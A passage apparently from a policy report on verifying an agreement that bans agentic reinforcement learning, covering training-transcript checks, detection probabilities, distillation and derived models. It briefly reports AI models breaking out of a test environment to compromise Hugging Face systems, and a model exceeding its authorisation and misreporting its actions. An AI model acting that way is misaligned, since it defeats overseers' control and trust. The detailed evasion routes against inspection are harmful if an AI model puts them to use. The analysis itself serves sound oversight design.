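The new tests take little compute. For each segment, the Verifier measures the loss on 1% of the declared texts at two checkpoints and on two comparison samples of the same size. Measuring loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same data, so the four measurements take 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the original run's compute. This excludes re-running suspicious segments, which the Verifier still needs to do.

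### Extra steps between declared checkpoints

The memorisation tests do not work for training that a developer leaves out of an otherwise truthful record, because the Verifier can measure how well a model has memorised a text only if it has the text, and it does not have the undeclared data.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2 by adding undeclared data to one of the 18 segments. In one version, the addition amounted to 50% of the segment and came from OpenWebText, like the declared data. In the other, it amounted to 5% and came from GitHub, which hosts program code. Each segment contains about 490 million tokens, so the smaller addition was roughly 25 million tokens, less than 0.3% of the whole run. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual in either version.

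Two older methods did find the additions. The weights moved further in the altered segment than in its neighbours, which produced a visible spike. When the researchers re-ran the segment with only the declared data, the result was further from the saved checkpoint than hardware noise could explain. They repeated the experiment on the smallest Pythia model with an addition of 1/32 of a segment, and re-running the segment revealed that addition too.

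The same methods detect a transcript that joins two separate runs. When Choi and colleagues switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint, the weights changed abruptly and the model's memorization of all earlier segments disappeared. Before the join, the second run could have included any amount of undeclared training, including reinforcement learning.

Re-running is therefore the main protection against extra steps. Re-running a single segment of the GPT-2 experiment takes 1/18 (5.6%) of the training compute, four times as much as all the new tests together, so the Verifier has to choose which segments to re-run.

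If the weights show no spike, it can only choose at random. Let N be the number of segments, a the number that the developer altered and q the number that the Verifier re-runs. If re-running an altered segment always reveals the alteration, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − a, q) / C(N, q),

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. With 1,000 segments, 5 of them altered and 50 re-run, P is about 23%. The developer would escape detection more than three times out of four, although the Verifier had spent 5% of the cost of the original run. To reach 95%, the Verifier would have to re-run 450 segments. If the developer had altered 50 segments instead, the same 50 re-runs would catch it about 93% of the time.

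Random sampling is good at catching undeclared training that is spread across a run, but it can easily miss a short block. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would not detect a modest amount of data added to a few segments. They also list misreported settings and very small changes to the weights among the open problems.

The experiments added ordinary text and program code but no rollouts with rewards, so it is uncertain how visible a block of reinforcement learning would be. The Verifier could expect a spike if such a block moved the weights about as much as the GitHub data did, but would have to rely on the sampling odds if the block moved them much less.

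*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more recent system that leaves fewer gaps to search because it records every update instead of saving a checkpoint every thousand steps. Each record contains a code for the batch, a code for the optimiser's internal values, and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint at the end of one record must match the one at the start of the next, so an unrecorded step between them causes a mismatch. The system also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they follow the declared training program.

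Because the number of updates is large, replaying a random 1% of them can be enough to catch a false transcript. If a replay always exposes a false update, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 false updates and over 99% for 500.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It reliably detected added data, which the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues could not do. But the two approaches need different kinds of trust. Choi and colleagues examine files after training, whereas the faster version of this system relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge, extract or alter this program. They name a cryptographic alternative that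 is slower but does not need this assumption.

Their application is academic research, where the assumption may be reasonable, but it is much less secure against a state that owns the machines. Shavit notes that security experts expect even protections built into chips to fail against an owner with unlimited physical access. The Verifier also needs the complete starting state of the run, so a certified start is still needed.

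Other researchers are trying to make the comparison itself require fewer resources. *OVIG* (2026) checks training by measuring differences between gradients, and uses measurements to set the boundary between harmless numerical variation and a false record.

### Why the uniqueness defence does not cover online reinforcement learning

The certified start and order both depend on a hash of the dataset, so the dataset must exist before training begins. In online reinforcement learning it does not, because the model generates its own training data during training. In the web shop example, the weights from the first update generate the rollouts for the second, so the developer cannot hash those rollouts in advance.

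Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings at the start of a run, but sees no obvious way to extend this to online reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, and leave a defence for such training to future research.

This limit affects reinforcement learning that a developer declares. If a tool-only agreement bans reinforcement learning without exception, a compliant developer has none to declare, and the Verifier can apply the full set of tests to supervised runs. If the agreement permits some, such as RLHF or the training of narrow agents, the Verifier could re-run those updates from the declared rollouts and confirm that they lead to the next checkpoint. But it would have no assurance that the developer had used those rollouts, because that part of the run lacks the defence against a second,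 invented history.

Choi and colleagues offer a partial workaround for large-batch training. A developer could collect a large set of rated answers, freeze it, compute a new seed from its hash, train on it in the prescribed order, and only then collect the next set. Each set must be large enough that nobody could find a convenient order by trial and error. The developer would also need to save at least two checkpoints for every pass through a set, because the memorisation test can only identify which segment a text belongs to. Methods that update the model after every few rollouts would not fit this scheme.

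Liu and Sharma's system addresses the same difficulty differently, by recording each batch when the run uses it, so the data need not exist beforehand. They say it works for any update that depends only on the weights, the optimiser's values and the batch. An update from recorded rollouts could meet this condition, but their experiments cover only ordinary language model training. The record would also not show where the rollouts came from.

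A log of the rollouts could help with this last point. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained small networks by reinforcement learning on two simple control tasks, recorded every action in a tamper-evident log, and then repeated the actions in the same simulated environment. Exact repetition confirms that the recorded actions lead to the recorded results. Liu warns that it does not recover the weights, gradients or random numbers behind the actions, and cannot show that whoever kept the log was honest. An inspector could use such a log to check that a permitted rollout was possible, but would need other evidence to connect that rollout with a change in the weights.

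### What a rule on fixed datasets would achieve

An agreement could help inspectors use this limit by requiring every run to train on a dataset fixed in advance, with the run's starting point and data order derived from the dataset's hash. Online reinforcement learning cannot satisfy this rule because its data are generated during training. A developer that declared an online run would fail the check, and one that presented it as supervised training would need a false history that passes the uniqueness tests.

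The rule would not show that the data are harmless. A fixed dataset can contain rollouts collected earlier, so the inspector would still have to examine its contents. If the data are confidential, cryptographic methods might help. Akgül and colleagues mention protocols that certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing the examples.

The rule would also burden legitimate work. RLHF commonly uses answers that the model has just produced, so the rule would exclude much of it unless developers switched to large fixed batches. *SciCheck* argues more generally that researchers often search for a good training procedure as they go along, so a system for tracking research cannot demand that they fix it in advance. A rule on datasets is less restrictive, since a developer could try several datasets and settings and fix one for each attempt. But every attempt would then be a run with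 its own transcript to store and check. That burden may be acceptable for the largest runs but excessive for small experiments.

As with any check on a transcript, the benefit extends only to runs that the developer declares.

### The data trust as a test of a negative claim

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed using proof-of-learning for almost the same purpose as a tool-only agreement would. It suggested a public trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. A licensed company would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would have to verify that the company had used no other dataset.

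Chan and colleagues propose hidden signatures for one part of the task, showing that a company used the trust's data. The trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data, and a model trained on it should respond to those inputs with the planted answers. They are unsure whether any method can meet all the requirements for such signatures. Even a perfect signature would show only that the company used the trust's data, because it would still appear if the company also trained on data it had collected itself.

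For the negative claim, they use the protocol of Jia and colleagues, with the trust as the Verifier. The randomness test on the first checkpoint is meant to catch a company that trained on a private dataset beforehand. The trust also re-runs the selected segments with its own data.

Suppose a company trains first on a private collection and then on the licensed data. If it declares only the second stage, the declared starting weights should fail the randomness test. If it declares a random start but leaves out the private stage, the weights have to jump between two checkpoints, and re-running that segment should expose the jump. If it mixes a small amount of private data into a few segments, the trust's chance of catching it depends on the sampling odds described above. The same reasoning applies if the company hides reinforcement learning instead of private data.

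Chan and colleagues concede that no method for choosing which checkpoints to compare has a formal security guarantee. The certified start and order would strengthen their scheme considerably, because the trust already holds the dataset and could compute the seed itself. The trust could also hand out the data in fixed portions and record which company received each one. An inspector under a tool-only agreement would have neither advantage, because the developer assembles its own data.

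Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would show only that the company used no other data to train the final checkpoint. Chan and colleagues recognise that the company could continue training on private data after the check and release the resulting model instead. They treat this as a separate problem and propose different methods for it.

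## Can honestly declared supervised training carry over the results of reinforcement learning?

A transcript can be true, cover every step of its run and list only supervised training, even though much of the model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. This can happen in two ways. A developer can collect a model's own attempts at a task, discard the failures and train on the rest, which in the simplest case changes the weights in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step. The developer can also train on text from another model that went through reinforcement learning. Neither method requires a false statement, so re-running the steps or proving them in zero knowledge will only confirm that the transcript is accurate.

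### Why imitating successes can equal a reinforcement learning step

Take a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let τ be a rollout, R(τ) its reward, and p_θ(τ) the probability that a model with weights θ produces it. The model's success rate is

ρ = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. The policy gradient ∇ρ is the direction of change in the weights that raises this success rate fastest. REINFORCE without a baseline moves the weights in that direction. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

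∇ρ = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ].

Failed rollouts have a reward of 0 and drop out. Successful ones make up a share ρ of all attempts, which gives

∇ρ = ρ · E[ ∇log p_θ(τ) | success ].

Supervised training raises the log-probability of its target texts, so the average on the right is the update direction of supervised fine-tuning on the successful rollouts. The supervised gradient is therefore the policy gradient divided by the success rate. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves this identity for tasks with any number of steps, so it also covers agentic training. The environment's replies affect a rollout's probability too, but they do not depend on the weights, so they add nothing to the gradient.

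Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the same shopping instruction, and two end with the right purchase. Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions that would make those two attempts more likely.

- The policy gradient averages over all eight attempts and gives (g₁ + g₂) / 8.
- Supervised fine-tuning averages over the two it kept and gives (g₁ + g₂) / 2.

With the invented values g₁ = (0.8, 0) and g₂ = (0, 0.4), the first result is (0.1, 0.05) and the second is (0.4, 0.2). They point the same way, and the second is four times as long because the success rate is one in four. A learning rate of 0.004 for the first and 0.001 for the second would produce identical weights. The developer could truthfully record this step in a transcript under either name, and the Verifier would reach the same checkpoint from either description.

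### Where the two methods differ

Most current reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model produces a group of answers. GRPO uses the group's average reward as a baseline, subtracts it from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example with two successes in eight, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the update also makes the six failed attempts less probable. Subtracting a fixed baseline would not change the average update over infinitely many attempts, but it changes the update in any real batch.

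These negative weights are useful to an inspector because there is no reason for ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make its target texts less probable. Still, supervised learning and reinforcement learning are mathematically close. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, with rewards of 0 or 1 spread evenly over an answer, GRPO amounts to weighted supervised learning on correct and incorrect answers. Dropping the incorrect answers also benefits the developer. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), negative examples can make training collapse, while an objective without them has an upper limit and stays stable.

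The identity holds only while the rollouts come from the current weights, and after one update they come from an older version of the model. Reinforcement learning would then collect new rollouts or correct for the difference, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually takes many steps on the same rollouts. Russo shows that these later steps lead towards a fixed target, a model that acts as the original did when it succeeded. Reaching that target exactly can never lower the success rate, but the gain may be tiny. If a model chooses with equal probability between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

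In a task with many steps, imitation also gives every action in a successful rollout the same weight, including a pointless detour or a choice that worked only by luck. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second model to estimate the future reward at each point, which helps separate useful actions from useless ones. Supervised methods can copy part of this. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge every step of a coding agent's rollouts. During training, the student still saw the bad steps as context but was not trained to produce them.

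### Rejection sampling and expert iteration

Developers use this overlap on purpose. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they sample many attempts from a model, keep those that pass a check and fine-tune on them. Expert iteration repeats this cycle, sampling each time from the latest version of the model. Russo describes rejection sampling as core to how developers refine language models after pre-training. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists GLM-4.5, a July 2025 model, as a product of both expert iteration and reinforcement learning.

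How much of the effect of reinforcement learning these methods reproduce seems to depend on how often the developer collects new samples. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared them on number puzzles with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights. Before training, the model solved 67.3% of 300 test puzzles. After training on the same 73 puzzles, the average scores were:

- 66.9% after one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning
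- 70.1% after three rounds, each with samples from the latest model
- 77.8% after GRPO, which collected new samples 300 times.

Three rounds therefore closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. The gain was 3.2 points, not much more than the 2.3 points by which the same model's score could change when Chaudhry tested it on a different machine. GRPO also had advantages other than frequent sampling, since it learned from failures and used a higher learning rate. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task.

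Chaudhry cites two earlier studies in which filtered training came close to GRPO. Both drew new samples from the current model at every iteration, which Chaudhry did not test. The results are compatible if filtered training is a weak substitute for reinforcement learning when done in a single round but a strong one when repeated often with new samples from the current model. A transcript for a tool-only agreement should therefore record how many times the developer sampled new training data from the latest checkpoint.

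A rule requiring fixed datasets would not prevent expert iteration, because each round trains on its own finished dataset. With three rounds, the inspector would receive three valid supervised transcripts, and only the origin of the second and third datasets would show the loop.

### Learning from a model that went through reinforcement learning

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of another model that was trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers call this process distillation, the model that writes the data the teacher, and the model that learns from it the student.

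DeepSeek provides the best-known example. In its experiment with reinforcement learning alone, a large base model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company then combined reinforcement learning with supervised stages to make DeepSeek-R1, and used it to generate 800,000 training samples. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on these samples, four Qwen and two Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to any of the six. Their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% for the smallest to 72.6% for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

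DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model of that size, for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled model did better on every test:

| Test | Supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Direct reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

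Part of the advantage could come from the teacher's size, since DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than its students. But DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model on the same large base, scored only 39.2% on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter student scored far higher, so a good deal of its ability must have come from the training that turned the base into DeepSeek-R1. An inspector examining the student's own transcript would find a single stage of supervised fine-tuning.

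DeepSeek's mathematics training gave one reward per answer, so it was not agentic under the formal definition. It shows that text can carry over the results of reinforcement learning, but an inspector would also want evidence that this holds for agents.

### Training on the recorded actions of agents

Developers of software agents now routinely train models to imitate recorded rollouts. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning on long teacher rollouts the dominant way to teach open models to investigate and repair software. According to *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), even developers who use reinforcement learning for coding agents typically begin with strong supervised training.

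*SWE-Next* (2026) recorded two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, working on real software problems for up to 40 steps per attempt. It then fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights on 3,700 selected rollouts. A transcript of this fine-tuning would show ordinary supervised learning with a fixed dataset. Whether the Qwen models inherited results of agentic reinforcement learning depends on how Anthropic and OpenAI trained the commercial models, which an inspector cannot learn from the 3,700 rollouts.

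Selecting by result can improve such training. Slinko and colleagues tested an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Discarding failed rollouts raised the share of problems it solved by 2.4%, while keeping them and excluding only the bad steps raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

Training a student only on a teacher's correct answers introduces a reward, even if the teacher never went through reinforcement learning. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the student learns to imitate the teacher's distribution over answers, reweighted by the reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is the same target that Russo describes, but a different model learns to reach it.

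*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the report on a model for robots and other physical systems, shows how a model's weights and its training data can have separate histories. The developers first trained one version by reinforcement learning and had it write four candidate solutions per question. They filtered these solutions and used them to train a new version from the clean pre-training checkpoint. The new version received no reinforcement learning updates until a second stage of reinforcement learning. If the developers had stopped before that stage, the chain of trust would have led from the final weights back to a random start without passing through any reinforcement learning.

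Most of these studies measure skill, not whether a student also takes on the tendencies that Bengio and colleagues worry about, such as exploiting gaps in a reward. A student could learn from an agent how to repair software without learning to seek reward as such. But if the teacher passed some tests through a loophole, a pass/fail filter would keep those rollouts and the student would learn to imitate them. The transfer of abilities is therefore a better-supported reason to cover distillation in an agreement than the transfer of goals.

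### A ban on a loss function

An agreement could prohibit any update whose loss function weights a multi-step rollout by its reward. An inspector can use the transcript to determine whether each declared step complies, by reading the loss function in the code and re-running segments to confirm it.

A ban on all reward-weighted losses would also cover every supervised loss. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1. The ban would therefore have to refer to weights that depend on how well an attempt turned out.

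Even a carefully written ban on reinforcement learning allows rejection sampling, expert iteration and distillation. A developer can move the reward out of the loss function and into the program that selects the data, and the updates will then look like any other supervised training. But the ban would restrict little harmless work, mainly narrow agents and bounded coding assistants, as long as it applies only to multi-step rollouts.

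### A ban on a feedback loop

A second wording would prohibit training a model on its own multi-step outputs after someone has scored them or selected them by result. It would cover GRPO, rejection sampling and expert iteration, because in all three the model acts, receives a score and learns from the scored attempts.

A transcript can only partly show where the training texts came from. It contains the texts themselves, so an inspector may recognise tool calls and replies from an environment. If the developer also declares the checkpoint and random seeds that produced the rollouts, the Verifier could try to regenerate a few of them. But nothing in a text identifies the model that wrote it, so a developer could present its own model's rollouts as the work of an outside teacher or of human experts, and the updates would be exactly the same.

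The word "own" creates another gap because it leaves out distillation from a different model. It is also unclear whether the word covers the method in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, where one version of the model wrote the data and another version from the same pre-training checkpoint was trained on that data. Drafters could close the gap by prohibiting training on scored rollouts from any model.

That broader ban would cover some very limited tools. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a planning system that only decides which of 21 specialised programs to call at each step. Its developers kept a rollout for training only if an external checker confirmed that it ended in a valid plan. If a model produced those rollouts, using them would count as multi-step training on scored outputs, yet few people would call the resulting system a general autonomous agent. An exemption for systems with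 a short, fixed list of actions could protect such work, and an inspector could check that list in the code.

### A ban on a kind of behaviour

The third option is to prohibit any model that can carry out long tasks on its own, whether its abilities came from reinforcement learning, a teacher model's rollouts or human text. This criterion is close to Aguirre's test for strong autonomy.

A transcript is of almost no help here, because an inspector cannot calculate a model's abilities from a list of training steps. The Verifier would have to test the finished model, and the result would also depend on how many attempts the test allows. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model solved the puzzles in 42.5% of single attempts, and the GRPO models in 70% to 77%. With 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. A limit based on single attempts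 would therefore clearly separate the untrained model from the GRPO models, which a limit based on 64 attempts would not do.

This ban allows agentic reinforcement learning that has not yet produced a strong agent, including the early part of a run that would later produce one. It would also prohibit dependable coding assistants and research tools that many users want, even if their developers had never used a reward in training.

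For an inspector, the feedback-loop wording is the most useful of the three if it covers scored rollouts from any model. It addresses the process that produces the ability, which an inspector can investigate before the model is finished. Checking the loss function would be an easy first test, and a limit on behaviour could catch agents that arose in some other way. The feedback-loop wording works only if the inspector can find out where the training data came from.

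### Why a data-origin record has to reach back to the models that wrote the data

A data-origin record states where each part of a dataset came from and what the developer did to it. Akgül and colleagues' system ties its training proof to such a record, a manifest that lists data sources, processing steps and licences. It can also enforce quotas on how much of each category the training uses. An agreement could set the quota for scored agent rollouts to zero.

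The record would have to name every model that wrote, rewrote or scored a text. For one small dataset, for example, DeepSeek used an experimental model it had trained by reinforcement learning alone to write solutions, kept those with correct answers, and then had DeepSeek-V3 improve the wording. A record that listed only the final author would name DeepSeek-V3 and omit the model that produced the reasoning.

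An inspector must check the teacher's own history as well as its name. Suppose model A is trained with agentic reinforcement learning, model B trains on A's rollouts, and model C trains on B's. The record for C names B, and B's transcript contains only supervised steps, so the inspector discovers A only by examining the origin of B's data. The record must therefore go back to models with no agentic reinforcement learning anywhere in their lineage, or to data that no model wrote.

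This is harder than following the chain of trust for weights, because a set of weights usually has one predecessor, while a dataset can have hundreds of sources, each with its own history. *SWE-Next* used two commercial models, and its developers could name them but could not supply Anthropic's or OpenAI's training records. An agreement could require teacher models to have their own certificates, but developers would then have to stop using most commercial models as teachers until the companies behind them took part.

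Web text cannot have a complete record of its origin. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model of DeepSeek-R1 only on web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add model-written text. But the supplement to the journal version of its report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), acknowledges that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. A strict rule against data of unknown origin would rule out pre-training on recent web text.

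A cut-off date would be a more practical rule for such text. DeepSeek used one in an experiment to make sure that a base model had not seen the outputs of reasoning models. It chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. An agreement could accept web text from before a certain date without further records, and require developers to filter agent rollouts out of later text. The filters would miss some, but scattered fragments are probably less of a concern than a dataset of thousands of selected rollouts.

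The record is also the developer's own declaration. A hash fixes the content of a text, and a training proof shows that the text entered an update, but neither calculation uses the record's entry for who wrote it. If a developer labels an agent's rollouts as human demonstrations, the quota system will count them in the wrong category and every proof will still be valid. To check the label, an inspector would need evidence from where the text was produced, such as the teacher's usage logs or the employment records of its supposed human authors.

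## What does a certificate say about copies of the certified weights?

The checks described so far trace a set of weights back to the steps, data and earlier models that produced it. A tool-only agreement also restricts what a developer does with the weights afterwards, including with copies. Suppose a developer has certified weights A, produced by supervised learning alone, and trains a copy of them by agentic reinforcement learning to produce weights B. A's certificate stays true because it covers only the path that led to A.

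B is a derived model, meaning someone made it from a copy of existing weights by further training or by adding an adapter. If the developer declared B, it would have to supply a transcript for B that included the reinforcement learning.

Baker and colleagues distinguish positive rules from negative rules. A positive rule requires a developer to carry out some computation, so the Verifier only has to confirm that the declared work is correct. A negative rule forbids some computation, such as agentic reinforcement learning, so the Verifier must also investigate undeclared work.

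Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, partly to show that the procedure is technically feasible. He concedes that this "would not prove the companies hadn't also trained undisclosed models".

### How much the certificate changes the odds that B exists

Bayes' rule gives a precise measure of how much the inspector learns. Let E be the event that B exists, and C the event that A's transcript passes every check. Then

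P(E | C) / P(not E | C) = [ P(E) / P(not E) ] × [ P(C | E) / P(C | not E) ].

The first factor on the right is the odds the inspector gave to B's existence before seeing the certificate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the certificate if B exists divided by its probability if B does not.

Suppose the inspector starts with a 30% suspicion that B, a later copy of A, exists. An honest transcript for A passes 99% of the time whether or not B exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, and the suspicion stays at 30%. A more rigorous proof of A's training would raise both probabilities to 100% and leave the ratio at 1.

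In a voluntary scheme, developers who certify their models may be more honest than those who don't, so a certificate would be evidence of the developer's character. If 90% of compliant developers and 60% of violators obtained certificates, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 / 0.9, and a certificate would lower the inspector's suspicion from 30% to about 22%. This effect disappears once certification is compulsory, because every developer has to take part. It would also be weak against a covert adversary, which has a strong incentive to certify A.

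### When the certificate does bear on B

The likelihoods differ if A and B have to share a fixed supply of chips. Suppose the Verifier knows that a developer has access to only 1,000 chips, which provide 30,000 chip-days of computing in 30 days. If the Verifier confirms that training A took 29,000 of these, a run for B that needed 5,000 cannot have taken place in the same period. The certificate is then evidence against B because it accounts for chips that B would have needed.

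This reasoning applies only to that month. The developer could copy A a year later and train B then. The certificate for A never expires, but evidence that nobody has trained a copy has to be renewed for as long as a copy exists.

Records on the chips could also separate the two cases. In Shavit's system, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) stores hashes of the weights in memory at random moments. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must supply a transcript that explains every hash they find. Developers must do this even for small runs, because without a transcript the inspectors cannot tell whether the weights came from a small run or a large one. A hash stored during B's training would not match anything in A's transcript.

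The value of such an inspection depends on the size of the hidden run. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 chips spent ten days training B:

- Each of the 100 chips has a 1 − e⁻¹ = 63% chance of holding at least one snapshot from the run.
- A chip chosen at random from all 1,000 therefore has a 6.3% chance of holding one.
- An inspection of 30 random chips finds at least one with a probability of about 86%.

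The inspectors have a 14% chance of finding nothing if B exists and a 100% chance if it does not, so finding nothing lowers the 30% suspicion to about 6%. But if training B took only ten chips for one day, the same inspection would miss it 97% of the time, and finding nothing would barely lower the suspicion. The 14% and 97% figures assume that the firmware works as intended and that the Verifier's list of chips is complete.

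A record of copying would be more direct evidence. If a log that the developer could not alter recorded every read of A's file, it would include the copy that became B. The log would be hard to interpret, though, because a company that offers A to users has to load the weights onto many chips, which would also create entries. The inspector would need to know the purpose of each copy and have a way to check some of them.

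Ordinary storage provides no such log. Shavit acknowledges that once a developer has produced a model in violation of a rule, its weights may "be copied undetectably". Certified weights can be copied the same way, since they are also ordinary files. Weights are also cheap to store. One trillion weights at two bytes each occupy 2 terabytes, and Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a drive of that size. They prefer to track chips because large-scale AI computing is specialised and takes up a lot of physical space, whereas datasets and algorithms take up very little. Their comparison does not include weights, but a file that fits on one drive also takes up very little space.

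### Developers routinely build several models from one base

AI developers routinely copy a model and train the copy. DeepSeek, for example, used the same large base model for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and an experiment with reinforcement learning alone. If an inspector had certified that base, the certificate would have been just as valid after each of these training runs as before it.

A company may reuse a base model even after cancelling a model built on it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model sometimes exceeded its authorisation and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its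 next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

If that base were A, the shelved model and each future GPT-6 model would be separate derived models. The Digital Trends article does not name the training methods OpenAI would use, but they are likely to include reinforcement learning, because OpenAI already applies it to models it intends to deploy. The company paused such training for two weeks after a security incident in July, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт.

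An agreement that required certificates only for released models would not solve the problem. In the July incident, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Стандарт reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, played the main part. The incident shows that a company can hold a highly capable model that no customer ever uses, and B could be such a model. The models involved had no connection with Astra, so they are not an example of branching from its base.

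Companies may also apply different standards to the two groups. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wants internal development to be safe too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Under a tool-only agreement, the ban would apply equally to both groups because it concerns how a developer trained a model.

### Adapters leave the certified weights unchanged

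B does not have to be a complete second set of weights. It can consist of A and a small low-rank adapter, like those in the proof system of Liao and colleagues. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a matrix W, the adapted model calculates

W x + U V x,

where U and V are two narrow matrices that contain all the trained numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in U and 16 rows in V, the adapter needs only 131,072 for this matrix, which is less than 1% as many.

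This construction works with any loss function that has a gradient. A developer can calculate the policy gradient for U and V just as for W, and use it to make successful rollouts more probable. Liao et al. and Akgül et al. built their proof systems for supervised adapters, so their results do not show how much an agent can learn in so small a file. Still, an inspector should not judge what the combined model can do by the adapter's size, because the adapter redirects abilities that A already has.

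Adapters complicate an inspection in three ways. First, A's file doesn't change, so its hash still matches the certificate even when the developer runs A as an agent with an adapter. The inspector therefore needs to identify everything the developer loads with the certified weights.

Second, one base can have any number of adapters. A developer might hold a supervised adapter with a valid proof and an undeclared adapter trained by reinforcement learning. The proof covers only the supervised adapter.

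Third, training an adapter takes less memory than training all the weights, because the optimiser keeps internal values only for U and V, so it can be done on smaller equipment. Shavit's framework does not cover small-scale training, which he notes people can often do on a few consumer graphics cards. On monitored chips, a snapshot would have to include the adapter, because a snapshot of only the region with A's weights would look the same as ordinary use of A. Shavit points out that training programs store weights in different regions of memory, so the firmware first has to find them.

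### A duty to declare every derived model

An agreement could require developers to register every derived model together with its parent. If model B was derived from model A, B's entry might contain the hashes of both models, the training method and the hash of the training transcript that leads from A to B. An adapter for A would have its own entry listing A as its parent. For adapters, the inspector could use a proof like that of Akgül and colleagues to confirm that the declared training leads from the registered parent to the registered child. Distilled models would also need entries, but their important ancestors are the models that generated their training data.

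A register like this has one clear legal benefit, which is that the duty to register makes the existence of unregistered weights a violation in itself. Without that duty, an inspector who discovers B still has to prove that its training was forbidden, which may be difficult if the developer calls the training supervised. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which an agreement could define a developer's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation even if nobody has proved a substantive one.

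Inspectors who find unregistered weights B could also test whether they came from the certified weights A. Jia and colleagues compare such distances with the typical distance between two models of the same design from separate training runs. If the distance between A and B is only 1% of that, the two almost certainly share most of their training history. A might still not be B's parent, since both could descend from an earlier checkpoint. A large distance would not prove that B is unrelated to A, because the developer might have disguised the relationship.

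However, the register does not help inspectors find B. A covert adversary would leave B out, so A's entry would show no derived models whether or not B existed, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. The duty becomes useful only if inspectors have an independent chance of finding B, for example on a sampled chip.

Registration would also create a lot of paperwork. A developer that tries five learning rates on four datasets produces 20 models from A in one round of experiments, and repeating the round on each of them produces 400 more. Even changes that involve no further training would need new entries. For example, developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the file's hash. If the register omitted such versions, inspectors would keep finding unknown hashes with innocent explanations. Exempting short experiments would reduce the burden, but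 the exemption could also cover a short run of reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the weights in a few secured places

Another approach is to control the copies themselves. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart discuss this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as a way to let inspectors know everywhere a model is running. The weights would stay in the data centre where the developer trained them, or go only to a few others. Each site would be registered and very secure, probably with continuous monitoring.

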